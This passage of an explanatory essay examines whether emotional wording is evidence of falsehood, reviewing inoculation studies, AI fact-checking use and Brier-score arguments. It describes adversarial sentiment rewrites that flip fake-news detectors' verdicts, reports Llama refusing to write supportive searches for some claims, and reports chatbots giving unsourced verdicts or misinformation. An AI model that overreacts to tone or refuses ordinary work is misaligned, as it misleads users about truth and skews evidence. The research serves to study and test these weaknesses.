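Phillips and colleagues note that half of their headlines were false, whereas most of what people read is probably true. They caution that in that setting, emotional language may hurt discernment by making people doubt true claims. Strictly, discernment compares average belief in true and false claims, so the share of claims that are false affects overall accuracy rather than discernment.

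Suppose someone reads 1,000 charged headlines, 200 of them false, and the wording affects belief as it did in the experiment. The charged language reduces mistaken belief in the false headlines by a total of 70 points (200 × 0.35), but it also reduces correct belief in the true ones by 112 points (800 × 0.14). The two effects would balance if about 29% of the headlines were false, which is higher than the 25% that Science Feedback found for TikTok posts on contested topics. The exact threshold depends on how one scores the errors, but discounting charged claims is harder to justify when most claims are true.

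### Training people to spot emotional manipulation

Some psychologists want to strengthen people's distrust of emotional language through "inoculation", a term borrowed from vaccination. They show people a weakened example of a manipulation technique and explain how it works, hoping that people will resist the technique when they encounter it later.

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos, each about a different manipulation technique, including emotionally manipulative language. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content. A field study with 22,632 YouTube users also found that viewers became better at recognising manipulation.

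However, recognising emotional language is different from recognising falsehood. The researchers wrote the posts used in the experiments to be manipulative or neutral. Someone who learned to distrust every emotional post would do well on this test, but would also distrust a furious courier whose tips really had been stolen.

### Better discernment or more doubt about everything?

Training can make people reject more false claims either by improving their ability to tell false claims from true ones or by making them more likely to call any claim false. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) separate these effects with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general tendency to give one answer. The following invented example shows the difference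 for a reader who judges 100 false claims and 100 true ones.

| Invented example | False claims judged false | True claims judged false (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 20 |
| After a general shift towards "false" | 80 | 30 |
| After an improvement in discernment | 80 | 20 |

After either kind of training, readers catch ten more false claims, so a researcher who tested only false claims couldn't tell the two kinds of training apart. The general shift also produces ten more false alarms. Suppose each claim seems true to the reader to some degree, and the reader calls it false if it falls below a cut-off. If the true and false claims form bell curves of equal width, the averages of the two curves are about 1.4 standard deviations apart in both of the first two rows, and only the cut-off has moved. In the last row they are about 1.7 apart, because the reader has become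 better at telling true claims from false ones.

A general shift does more damage when most claims are true. If 200 of 1,000 claims were false, the reader in the example would make 220 mistakes before training, 280 after the general shift, and 200 with better discernment.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach players common misinformation techniques. When the true and fake news items were comparable, playing the games didn't help people tell them apart, but made them more likely to call any item false. People may already be too inclined to doubt true information, and this would make that worse. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes work by psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, who conclude that people are quite good at telling true from false information, and that bias more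 often leads them to doubt truths than to believe falsehoods.

Higham and others explain in a separate paper that researchers who compare average ratings can mistake a general shift for better discernment. The points on a rating scale may not be equally far apart in people's minds. A little extra doubt might move a claim from "possibly false" to "probably false" but not from "probably true" to "possibly true". Average belief would then fall more for false claims than for true ones, even though people were no better at telling them apart. Phillips and colleagues also compared average ratings, so this might explain part of the 2.5-fold difference they found.

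Other kinds of warning may have the same side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. The experiments didn't test inoculation, so they show only that general distrust is a realistic risk.

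Researchers who favour inoculation have several replies. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* suggests that some of the extra scepticism may come from study design. For example, it makes sense for participants to become more suspicious in a test where most of the items are false. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that inoculation games improve discernment if players also practise judging items and get feedback. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, which pooled 42 studies, found that inoculated people judged misinformation less credible, by 0.36 standard deviations, and real information more credible, by 0.20, whereas a general shift towards answering "false" would have lowered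 both ratings.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. They applied signal detection theory, the critics' own method, to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, and found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news. They say this happened "without inducing response bias" (quoted in Stafford, *Helping people spot misinformation*), meaning that participants didn't become more inclined to judge news false in general. Two of the team, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, also helped create the inoculation videos, but their analysis is much larger than the one it answers. It is good evidence that inoculation doesn't just make people doubt everything.

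It is weaker evidence that people should learn to distrust emotional language in particular. If the unreliable items in these experiments were emotional and the reliable ones calm, people could improve their scores by becoming suspicious of emotion. This would appear as better discernment under signal detection theory, because the test would include no true emotional claims for them to wrongly reject.

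A fairer test would include emotionally charged and flat versions of both true and false headlines. A 2023 study by Pennycook and colleagues used such headlines, and its control group was the 509 people in Phillips and colleagues' experiment. Phillips and colleagues report that inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people in the 2023 study tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers combined it with a reminder to think about accuracy. This suggests that the reminder may matter at least as much as knowing that emotional language can be manipulative.

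Even if the training works in a test, people may not use it while scrolling. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025). Partway through a simulated feed, participants watched either the emotional language video or one about an unrelated subject. The training reduced sharing of emotional posts only when every manipulative post in the feed was an artificial example of emotional manipulation. It had no effect on sharing when the feed also contained other manipulation techniques or consisted of real tweets.

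Real feeds are much more like the mixed ones, so a short video probably does little to stop people from sharing emotional posts, whether true or false. Wang and colleagues measured likes, shares and how long people looked at each post, but not what they believed, so the video could still have made people more doubtful of true emotional posts without changing what they shared.

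## What do AI systems already do with emotional wording?

On X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, ask "is this true?" and usually get an answer within seconds. If AI systems treat emotional wording as a sign of falsehood, that could affect a very large number of verdicts. The clearest evidence that some of them do comes from small models given only an article's text. In one such model, emotional wording affected the verdict far more than its weak link to falsehood justifies. There seems to be no similar published test of the strongest current models, and systems that look up evidence may depend much less on tone.

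AI systems that check claims differ in the information they use. A text-only classifier reads an article and labels it real or fake without looking anything up. It relies on what it learned in training, which may include some facts but also the typical styles of real and fake news. An evidence-retrieving system searches for documents about a claim and bases its verdict on them. A general assistant such as Grok or ChatGPT may or may not search the web before it replies.

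### How many people ask AI whether something is true

The best public figures on use are for Grok, because people talk to it publicly on X. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) uses a 10% random sample of the replies on X in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true". The sample had 47,899 requests, which implies about 480,000 in two months, or roughly 8,000 a day. Wack and Warren also cite Renault and colleagues, who counted 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025.

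In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 by purpose. About 18% asked Grok to verify something, and 37% asked for information. Private conversations with other assistants leave no public record, so the total number of "is this true?" questions is unknown. There also seem to be no good public figures on how many platforms or newsrooms use text-only classifiers or purpose-built systems that retrieve evidence.

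In Wack and Warren's 2026 sample, Grok called 51.4% of the posts true, counting only those it judged true or false. In the study by Renault and colleagues, an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%. But only 30.4% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without evidence. A reader of such an answer usually can't tell whether evidence or the post's tone led to the verdict.

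Tests of assistants in August 2026 had mixed results. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checker Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims, and got misinformation from more than one of them, even about claims it had already written about.

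### Changing the tone of an article

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, tested whether tone changes how a classifier labels news articles. They had a language model rewrite real and fake articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone and told it not to change the facts. The test articles came from two standard collections, with 90 on politics from PolitiFact and 1,584 on celebrities from GossipCop. Half of each set was fake.

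They first made the real articles negative and the fake ones positive, then gave them to four detectors. Researchers had trained two, RoBERTa and SheepDog, on labelled examples of real and fake news. SheepDog's training was also meant to stop it from relying on a publisher's writing style. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were small general-purpose language models with no special training for the task. The table gives their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that counts real and fake articles equally.

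| Detector | PolitiFact: original | PolitiFact: rewritten | GossipCop: original | GossipCop: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81 | 60 | 74 | 58 |
| SheepDog | 90 | 78 | 77 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 | 68 | 54 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 53 | 47 | 41 |

The trained detectors' scores fell the most, probably because they had learned from their training examples to associate certain tones with fake news. The untrained models' scores fell less, but they were lower to begin with, and a score of 54 on GossipCop is close to chance.

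Tahmasebi and colleagues gave Llama every article in a negative, a positive and a neutral tone and counted how many verdicts changed. On GossipCop, both emotional tones led Llama to reclassify more real stories as fake than the neutral tone did. The researchers had expected a negative tone to make articles look fake but a positive tone to make them look real. Llama had correctly accepted 633 of the 792 real stories in their original wording. It changed its verdict to "fake" for 299 of these in a negative tone, 260 in a positive tone and 81 in a neutral tone. It had also correctly identified 267 of the 792 fake stories, and it changed its verdict to "real" for 128 of these in a neutral tone, 34 in a negative tone and 26 in a positive tone.

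So Llama was more likely to label a story fake when its tone was emotional, whether positive or negative, and more likely to label it real when the tone was neutral. Anyone who wanted to get a fake story past it could have made the tone more neutral. The pattern is the same on PolitiFact, though the numbers are much smaller. Of the 22 fakes that Llama had caught, it missed 10 when they were given a neutral tone and 2 when they were given a negative one.

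The counts of changed verdicts leave out the stories that Llama had originally got wrong. Adding these back shows what tone did overall:

| GossipCop version | Real stories called fake | Fake stories called fake | All stories called fake | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 34% | 27% | 57% |
| Neutral | 20% | 25% | 23% | 52% |
| Positive | 51% | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| Negative | 54% | 64% | 59% | 55% |

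A negative tone more than doubled how often Llama labelled stories "fake", but its accuracy barely changed, because it mislabelled more real stories while correctly labelling many fake ones it had missed before. This is mostly the general shift towards "false" that critics of inoculation games worry about in people. The "fake" label also became less informative, because Llama applied it to fake stories only 1.2 times as often as to real ones, down from 1.7 times with the original wording.

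A changed verdict doesn't show how far a model's credence moved, since a story that Llama gave a 51% chance of being real could flip after a tiny change. But the evidence supports only a tiny change. The likelihood ratio estimated from Schlicht's PolitiFact statements was about 1.1 for negative wording. In a well-calibrated model that labels a story fake whenever the chance of falsehood passes 50%, that ratio would flip only stories with between a 50% and a 52% chance of being real. It's hard to believe that nearly half of the stories Llama had accepted were in that range. Unless tone is a much better clue in celebrity gossip than in politics, Llama was overreacting to it.

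### How far to trust the result

Llama also changed its verdict to "fake" on 81 real stories after neutral rewrites, so some of the flips come from the rewriting itself rather than from emotion. A fairer estimate of the effect of a negative tone is 299 minus 81, or 218 stories, about a third of those Llama had accepted.

A more serious worry is that the rewrites may have changed the facts. An expert compared 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles with the originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the language model had altered quotations. A real story with an altered quotation is no longer entirely true, so "fake" may be a reasonable verdict.

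This probably doesn't explain the whole effect. If 30% of the negative rewrites of the 633 accepted stories, about 190, changed a fact, and Llama called all of them fake for that reason, 109 of the remaining 443 stories would still have flipped. That is 25%, compared with 13% for a neutral tone. But ten articles are too few to establish that the true rate is near 30%, and nobody checked the GossipCop rewrites by hand.

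Tahmasebi and colleagues also rewrote the positive, negative and neutral versions of the PolitiFact articles in a neutral tone. Llama's scores on these were within two points of its score on the first set of neutral articles. This suggests that an article's final tone mattered more than the tone of the version it was rewritten from.

The largest limitation is the size of the models. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was already old when the paper appeared. Its behaviour is a good reason to test other systems for the same bias, but leading assistants may not share it.

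### Training a detector on neutral text

If tone misleads a detector, an obvious remedy is to neutralise the tone. Tahmasebi and colleagues did this in a system called AdSent. They rewrote all the training articles in a neutral tone and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results. AdSent also neutralises each new article before judging it.

On neutralised test articles, AdSent scored 88 on PolitiFact and 78 on GossipCop. SheepDog scored 83 and 40, and the untrained Llama scored 59 and 49. AdSent also did better than SheepDog on another test, in which a language model had rewritten real news in the style of tabloids and fake news in the style of respected outlets. But on the original PolitiFact articles, the two tied at 90.

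These scores show that a detector can do well without tone, but not whether tone is useful. AdSent was trained on neutralised articles and SheepDog wasn't, so a test on neutralised articles favours AdSent. AdSent also starts from a much larger model than SheepDog. It is the same size as the untrained Llama, but it was trained for the task. Any of these differences could account for much of AdSent's lead.

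A clean test would train one copy of Llama on the original articles and another on the neutralised ones, then score each on the kind of article it was trained on. If the two did equally well, tone would have added nothing. The paper doesn't include a Llama trained on the original text, so the closest comparison is between AdSent's scores on the two versions. It got about 81 of the 90 PolitiFact articles right in their original wording and 79 after neutralising. This small gap fits the idea that tone adds little, but AdSent might have missed any information in the tone because its training didn't let it learn from tone.

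### Joyful fakes and angry ones

A detector that learned to treat only anger as a sign of falsehood would still have trouble with other emotions. Guo, He and colleagues tested four detectors on articles that GPT-4o had rewritten with joy, happiness, anger or sadness (*Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, October 2026). One detector, SheepDog, correctly classified 89% of the original PolitiFact articles, but 84% of the angry rewrites, 80% of the sad ones, 76% of the joyful ones and 72% of the happy ones.

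Joy lowered accuracy more than anger in 9 of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset. The exceptions were two detectors on GossipCop and one on LUN, a third dataset made up mainly of political news. Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that political news is often angry, so an angry rewrite still resembles the detector's training data, while a joyful report about a budget dispute doesn't, whether or not it is true.

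On GossipCop, accuracy changed by only a few points for most detectors and hardly changed for SheepDog. The team suggests that celebrity news is already emotional, so adding more emotion makes less difference. But a detector's accuracy can stay steady while it labels more articles "fake", both real and fake ones, as happened when Llama judged negative rewrites. The paper reports accuracy and F1 scores but not how often each detector wrongly called a real article fake, which matters most to someone reporting something true but upsetting.

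Their own remedy gives the detector background information alongside the article. It usually beat SheepDog, but by less than four points on any set of rewrites. GPT-4o wrote this background from the original article, before the emotional wording was added. A real fact-checker would have only the emotional version to work from, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

### Simulated feelings are not credences

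A language model can also rate how a headline would make it feel, and these ratings differ between true and false headlines. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) asked four small models to imagine having emotions and rate 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines from Snopes and PolitiFact on six scales, such as calm to angry and fearless to fearful. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano.

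When the headlines weren't labeled true or false, all four models gave the false ones more negative ratings on all six scales. Of the ratings for false headlines, 57% were negative, compared with 41% for true ones. As evidence that a headline is false, a negative rating therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

This doesn't mean that the models rated the false headlines as unlikely to be true. The researchers didn't ask them how likely the headlines were, and distressing news can still seem plausible. The researchers also didn't match the true and false headlines by topic or wording, so the false ones may have described worse things.

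The ratings for labelled headlines make disbelief an even less likely explanation. When the prompt labelled a false headline as false, negative ratings fell from 57% to 13%, and positive ones rose from 15% to 68%. Three of the four models responded to a debunked horror story much as a relieved person would. If they had already rejected the unlabelled false headlines, we might expect them to have sounded relieved then too. However, the prompts with labels also asked the models to reflect on their response, so the comparison isn't perfect.

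The result is more useful as a rough measure of emotional content. The models weren't given the verdicts, unlike the annotators behind Yi's much larger ratio of 4.6. But the headlines kept their original wording, and the models may have been trained on some of the fact-checks, so the ratio of 1.4 could still reflect more than the events themselves.

AlDahoul and colleagues then told the models to pretend to be people of different races, genders and ages. In 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons, the models attributed more negative feelings to a Black persona than to a White one reading the same headline. The gap was about as large for headlines unrelated to race. The models also tended to attribute more negative feelings to Asian and female personas, while the effect of age varied between models.

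This shows a risk in letting a model guess how a person feels. If an assistant trusted claims less when it thought the person making them was angry, and was quicker to assume that a Black person was angry, it could trust the same words less from a Black person than from someone else. The finding doesn't show that the models disbelieve Black users, because the personas were readers, not people making claims.

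### When emotion makes an argument more convincing

Models don't always count emotion against a text. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) started with 250 pairs of English and German arguments. The arguments in each pair took the same side on the same topic, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o toned down the emotional argument, added emotion to the flat one, or did both, and people judged which argument in each version of the pair was more convincing.

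In 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection, changing the emotion didn't change people's judgement. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about eight percentage points. In a German collection of arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in only 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics call for factual evidence. Some of the changes are probably noise, because people don't always answer the same question the same way, so the balance between helping and hurting is more informative than the total number of changes.

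The same test on 11 language models gave similar results overall. Emotion helped more often than it hurt in all of them except Qwen2.5-7B. But the models were poor at predicting which arguments people would find more or less convincing with added emotion.

This seems to conflict with Llama treating emotional news as less trustworthy, and with the finding by Phillips and colleagues that people believe charged claims slightly less. But judging whether an argument is convincing is different from judging whether a claim is true. A speech about refugees can persuade someone to care about facts that nobody disputes. People also expect more neutral wording in news articles than in parliamentary speeches.

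The instructions mattered too. With one of Chen and Eger's three prompts, which included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, emotion hurt more often than it helped in GPT-3.5 and the smallest model. An assistant told to watch for manipulation might therefore penalise emotional wording more than it would otherwise.

### Systems that look up evidence

A system that can compare a claim with documents has less need to rely on tone. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied the fact-checking system HerO using Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that was easily swayed by the tone of celebrity news. HerO first has the model write an imaginary fact-check of the claim. It then uses this text to search a large store of documents, turns the results into questions and answers, and asks the model for a verdict.

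Giving Llama documents as evidence changed most of its verdicts. It answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of 500 claims without documents and 2.4% with them. The verdicts with and without documents matched on only 31% of the claims.

Bakke and Heggelund then tried to bias the search by having the model write imaginary fact-checks that supported the claim, refuted it or took a balanced view. Any two of the three searches had only about half of their documents in common, yet the verdicts hardly changed. The supportive version raised the share of claims rated "supported" from 28% to 32% and lowered the share rated "refuted" by four percentage points. The other two versions changed no category by more than 0.8 points.

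These 0–4% figures are changes in the totals, so a larger share of individual verdicts may have changed. If 50 of the 500 claims had moved from "supported" to "refuted" and another 50 had moved the other way, the totals would have stayed the same even though a fifth of the verdicts had changed. The supportive version scored slightly lower on the standard test for such systems, 0.48 compared with 0.52.

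The experiment also biased the search, not the wording of the claim. The final step still depends on a language model, so charged wording could influence the verdict there, but the study doesn't test this. It does suggest that a small model with documents to read can be fairly steady even when an earlier step pushes it in one direction.

The search stage was also biased. For 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, Llama refused at least once to write in support. It almost never refused to write against a claim. These refusals do little harm when the claim is false, but if a model also refuses to support true accusations that sound harmful or inflammatory, the system may search less thoroughly for evidence in their favour.

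### What larger models might do

No published study seems to have given the strongest current assistants the same true and false claims in emotional and flat wording and compared the probabilities they state. Such a test would show whether emotional wording sways them. The closest evidence comes from tests of moral judgement, which suggest that larger models may be much steadier than Llama-3.1-8B.

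Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took descriptions of everyday moral dilemmas, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one, and added an emotion felt by the narrator. Seven models then rated each action's acceptability on a seven-point scale. In Qwen-3-8B, a positive emotion raised the rating by 1.21 points on average and a negative one lowered it by 1.15. In GPT-5.1, the changes were 0.12 and 0.24 points.

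In a second test, the models rated reasonable and unreasonable versions of the same demand. Adding a negative emotion led Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the unreasonable version in 20% of cases, compared with 7% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 3% for GPT-5.1.

Llama-3.1-8B was among the models most affected by emotional wording in this test, so its verdicts on celebrity news probably overstate how much such wording would affect a leading assistant. This inference is uncertain because the test measured moral ratings rather than judgements of truth, and the steadier models may differ from the others in more than size.

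How upset the user sounds may matter less than how emotional the claim is. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, added angry, joyful, insecure or encouraging remarks to factual questions for GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy changed by about two percentage points at most, and by 0.1 points when the remarks were angry. But the model could recall the answers to those questions, such as which elements make up baking soda. When a tenant describes what her landlord did last night, an assistant can't recall the event and often can't look it up, so it may have little besides her words to go on.

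## What would an emotion discount do to calibration?

A fact-checker or AI assistant could lower its credence in emotional claims. This emotion discount makes credences more accurate only if it is about the right size and the checker doesn't already know where the claim came from. Even then the gain is small, and a discount that is too large can easily do ten times as much harm as ignoring emotion.

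### Scoring a discount

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far stated credences are from the truth. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The score is the average squared difference between that number and the stated credence, so lower is better. A credence of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Someone who gives every claim 50% always scores 0.25.

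If a share *p* of the claims in a group is true, and a checker gives all of them the credence *q*, then

average score = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the best possible score for a checker who can't tell the claims in the group apart. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for miscalibration. Because the error is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalty.

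In the invented stream from the first section, 20% of 1,000 claims were false and the likelihood ratio for emotion was 1.5. Of the 220 emotional claims, 73% were true, so 73% is the right credence for them. The table shows the penalty for some other credences.

| Invented example: credence in emotional claims | Likelihood ratio that would justify it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (ignoring emotion) | 1.0 | 0.005 |
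| 73% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 65% | 2.1 | 0.005 |
| 57% | 3.0 | 0.024 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.052 |

Giving emotional claims a 50% chance of being true adds about ten times as much error as ignoring emotion, or seven times as much by the logarithmic score, another common measure. A checker who says 65% does as well as one who ignores emotion and says 80%, because the right answer is halfway between the two. Anyone who assumes a ratio above about 2.1 would therefore do better to ignore emotion.

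A smaller true ratio leaves less room for error. If the true ratio is 1.1, the rough figure for Schlicht's PolitiFact statements, a checker who assumes more than 1.2 does worse than one who ignores emotion. Even assuming 1.5 is worse than ignoring emotion if the true ratio is below about 1.24. All the estimates for negative or extreme wording from fact-checked statements or labelled articles were below 1.24, so a checker who assumed 1.5 on the basis of charged wording alone would probably do worse than one who ignored it.

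Measuring the ratio precisely takes a lot of claims. Suppose a team checks 200 false claims and 200 true ones, and finds that 30% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones are highly emotional. The estimated ratio is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.06 to 2.13. The team couldn't rule out that emotion is nearly useless as evidence, and if it is, using the 1.5 estimate would make the team's credences worse.

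The most a checker could gain is also small. A checker who gives every claim in the stream an 80% chance of being true scores 0.160. One who uses emotion perfectly, giving emotional claims 73% and the rest 82%, scores 0.1585, which is less than 1% better.

### Counting the source twice

A likelihood ratio can be correct for a whole stream of claims and still make a checker's credences worse. Suppose reliable outlets supply 70% of claims, and 5% of those claims are false. Unreliable outlets supply the other 30%, and half of those claims are false. Claims from the unreliable outlets also tend to be more intense, but within each group, intensity is unrelated to truth.

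| Invented example | Claims | False | Intense | False among the intense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable outlets | 2,800 | 140 (5%) | 420 (15%) | 21 (5%) |
| Unreliable outlets | 1,200 | 600 (50%) | 480 (40%) | 240 (50%) |
| All outlets | 4,000 | 740 (18.5%) | 900 (22.5%) | 261 (29%) |

Across all outlets, 35% of false claims and 20% of true ones are intense, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8. As with the calm and loud outlets in the first section, this ratio comes entirely from the difference between the outlets, so once you know the outlet, intensity is no further evidence that a claim is false.

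A checker who looks up the outlet and then still multiplies the odds of falsehood by 1.8 because the claim is intense counts the outlet twice. The estimated chance that an intense claim is false rises from 5% to 8.7% for a reliable outlet, and from 50% to 64% for an unreliable one. The checker would then call the unreliable outlet's intense claims probably false, even though half of them are true.

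| Invented example: what the checker uses | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Only the overall share of false claims | 0.151 |
| Intensity | 0.148 |
| The outlet | 0.108 |
| The outlet, then the ratio of 1.8 as well | 0.111 |

Knowing the outlet improves the score about 13 times as much as knowing the intensity. If a checker who knows the outlet also counts intensity, this worsens the score by about 0.003, roughly as much as intensity improved it for the checker who couldn't see the outlet.

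A checker can make the same error with topic. If claims about miracle cures are both more emotional and more often false than claims about road repairs, a checker who already doubts miracle cures shouldn't doubt them again for being emotional. The discount is also unnecessary when a document settles the matter. For example, a checker who has read DoorDash's settlement doesn't need to discount an angry 2018 post about the company keeping couriers' tips.

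### Does emotion add anything in practice?

A direct test would use each claim's outlet, its topic and the evidence a search turns up to predict whether the claim is true, then add emotion as a predictor and see whether the Brier score improves. There seems to be no published test of this kind. The nearest evidence, from fake news detectors, suggests that emotion adds little.

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, showed how easily a detector can learn to recognise outlets instead of falsehoods. They trained a language model on news articles with source-level labels. The model was right 97% of the time on test articles from the same outlets, but its accuracy on articles from other outlets averaged 80% and varied widely with the choice of outlets.

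Signs of unreliability that are common to all outlets, such as a sensational tone, should have worked on unfamiliar outlets too. Since 80% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, some of what the model learned carried over, and emotion may have been part of it. But the 80% measures how well the model recognised unreliable outlets, not false articles. One article correctly reported that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million, but it counted as unreliable because it appeared in the Daily Mail.

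Topic caused a similar problem in FakeNewsNet, a dataset that includes the GossipCop celebrity stories. A simple model that used only the words in each headline classified about 78% of the stories correctly. The words that most strongly predicted unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Celebrity gossip is often emotional and false, so a measure of emotion could seem useful in this dataset only because it picks out celebrity stories.

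Information about the speaker seems to be more useful than tone. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, describes speakers' party, past accuracy and context as strongly predictive in a set of 12,836 PolitiFact statements. Madhyastha's own model, a work in progress, gets most of its accuracy from its component for prior beliefs about the source, but it measures emotion with a list of only 23 words, so this isn't a fair comparison of speaker information and tone.

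Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, came closer to testing whether emotion adds information beyond retrieved evidence. They had a model classify claims from Snopes and PolitiFact as true, false or a mixture, giving it ten search results for each claim. Adding measures of emotion raised the model's F1 score from 0.295 to 0.344 on Snopes and from 0.282 to 0.318 on PolitiFact.

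This only weakly supports using emotion, because random guesses among three answers would also score around 0.3. On Snopes, keeping only the nouns, verbs and adjectives raised the score almost as much, to 0.340, without adding any information. The original model also did at least as well when it saw only the search results and not the claim, so it was hardly checking claims against evidence. Kelk and colleagues conclude that style and tone have become "a crutch" for such models.

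Other teams have measured how much their detectors' performance drops without emotion features. In the results that *Emotion Detection for Misinformation* (2023) collects, the loss is often between 0.3 and 5 points out of 100. One detector, FakeFlow, fell from 96 to 91, but its designers also removed features for morality and hyperbole, and a standard language model without any of these features scored 93.

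A few detectors lost far more. One was trained on a different dataset and tested on GossipCop, where its accuracy was 80% with emotion and 45% without. Since 45% is worse than tossing a coin, the version without emotion had probably failed to adapt to celebrity news, so the gap is weak evidence of how informative emotion is. The review's figures also don't show which detectors would have kept their advantage on unfamiliar outlets.

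Outside the laboratory, Phillips and colleagues examined how often volunteer Community Notes writers rated posts on X as misleading. After adjusting for the number of notes, each extra percentage point of negative language in a post was associated with 0.04% more "misleading" ratings. That amounts to only about 3.5% more for posts at the 90th percentile of negative language (about 87%) than for those at the 10th (about 2%).

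A volunteer had already judged each of these posts worth a note. This supports the idea that emotion adds little once someone has looked at the content. But if volunteers rated most of the posts as misleading, emotional posts couldn't have been rated misleading much more often than the others.

### Fact-checkers' claims and everyday claims

The base rate of false claims is unusually high in research on misinformation. In Schlicht's data, 47% of the statements were false, because PolitiFact's journalists look for statements that seem doubtful. Most of what people see is more reliable than these statements.

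The Living Library's *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* summarises research finding that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, and news of any kind at most 14.2%. About 1% of the news they consumed was therefore fake. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* gives a figure of about 0.1% of a typical news diet, but that may actually be the share of all media.

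*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) used data on all active American adults on the two platforms. Sources that repeatedly published misinformation supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). But 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%, such sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

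These are shares of content from certain sources, not shares of false claims. In the UTS article, the researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice. Unflagged misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers flagged.

The figures are also from 2020, before Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Exposure may have risen since then, but *Little change in a changing landscape* (2026) tracked German adults' web browsing and reports little change in exposure to untrustworthy news between 2017 and 2024.

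The rates are much higher for contested topics. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) found misinformation in 15% of Facebook posts, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X and 8% on Instagram, weighted by views. Half of the search terms used to find the posts were ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The rates are therefore probably higher than for ordinary posts on the same topics.

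The next table applies the invented ratio of 1.5 to three of these base rates and shows the penalty for two simple policies. It treats PolitiFact's partly true statements as not false.

| Stream | Share false | Chance that an emotional claim is false | Penalty for ignoring emotion | Penalty for a credence of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
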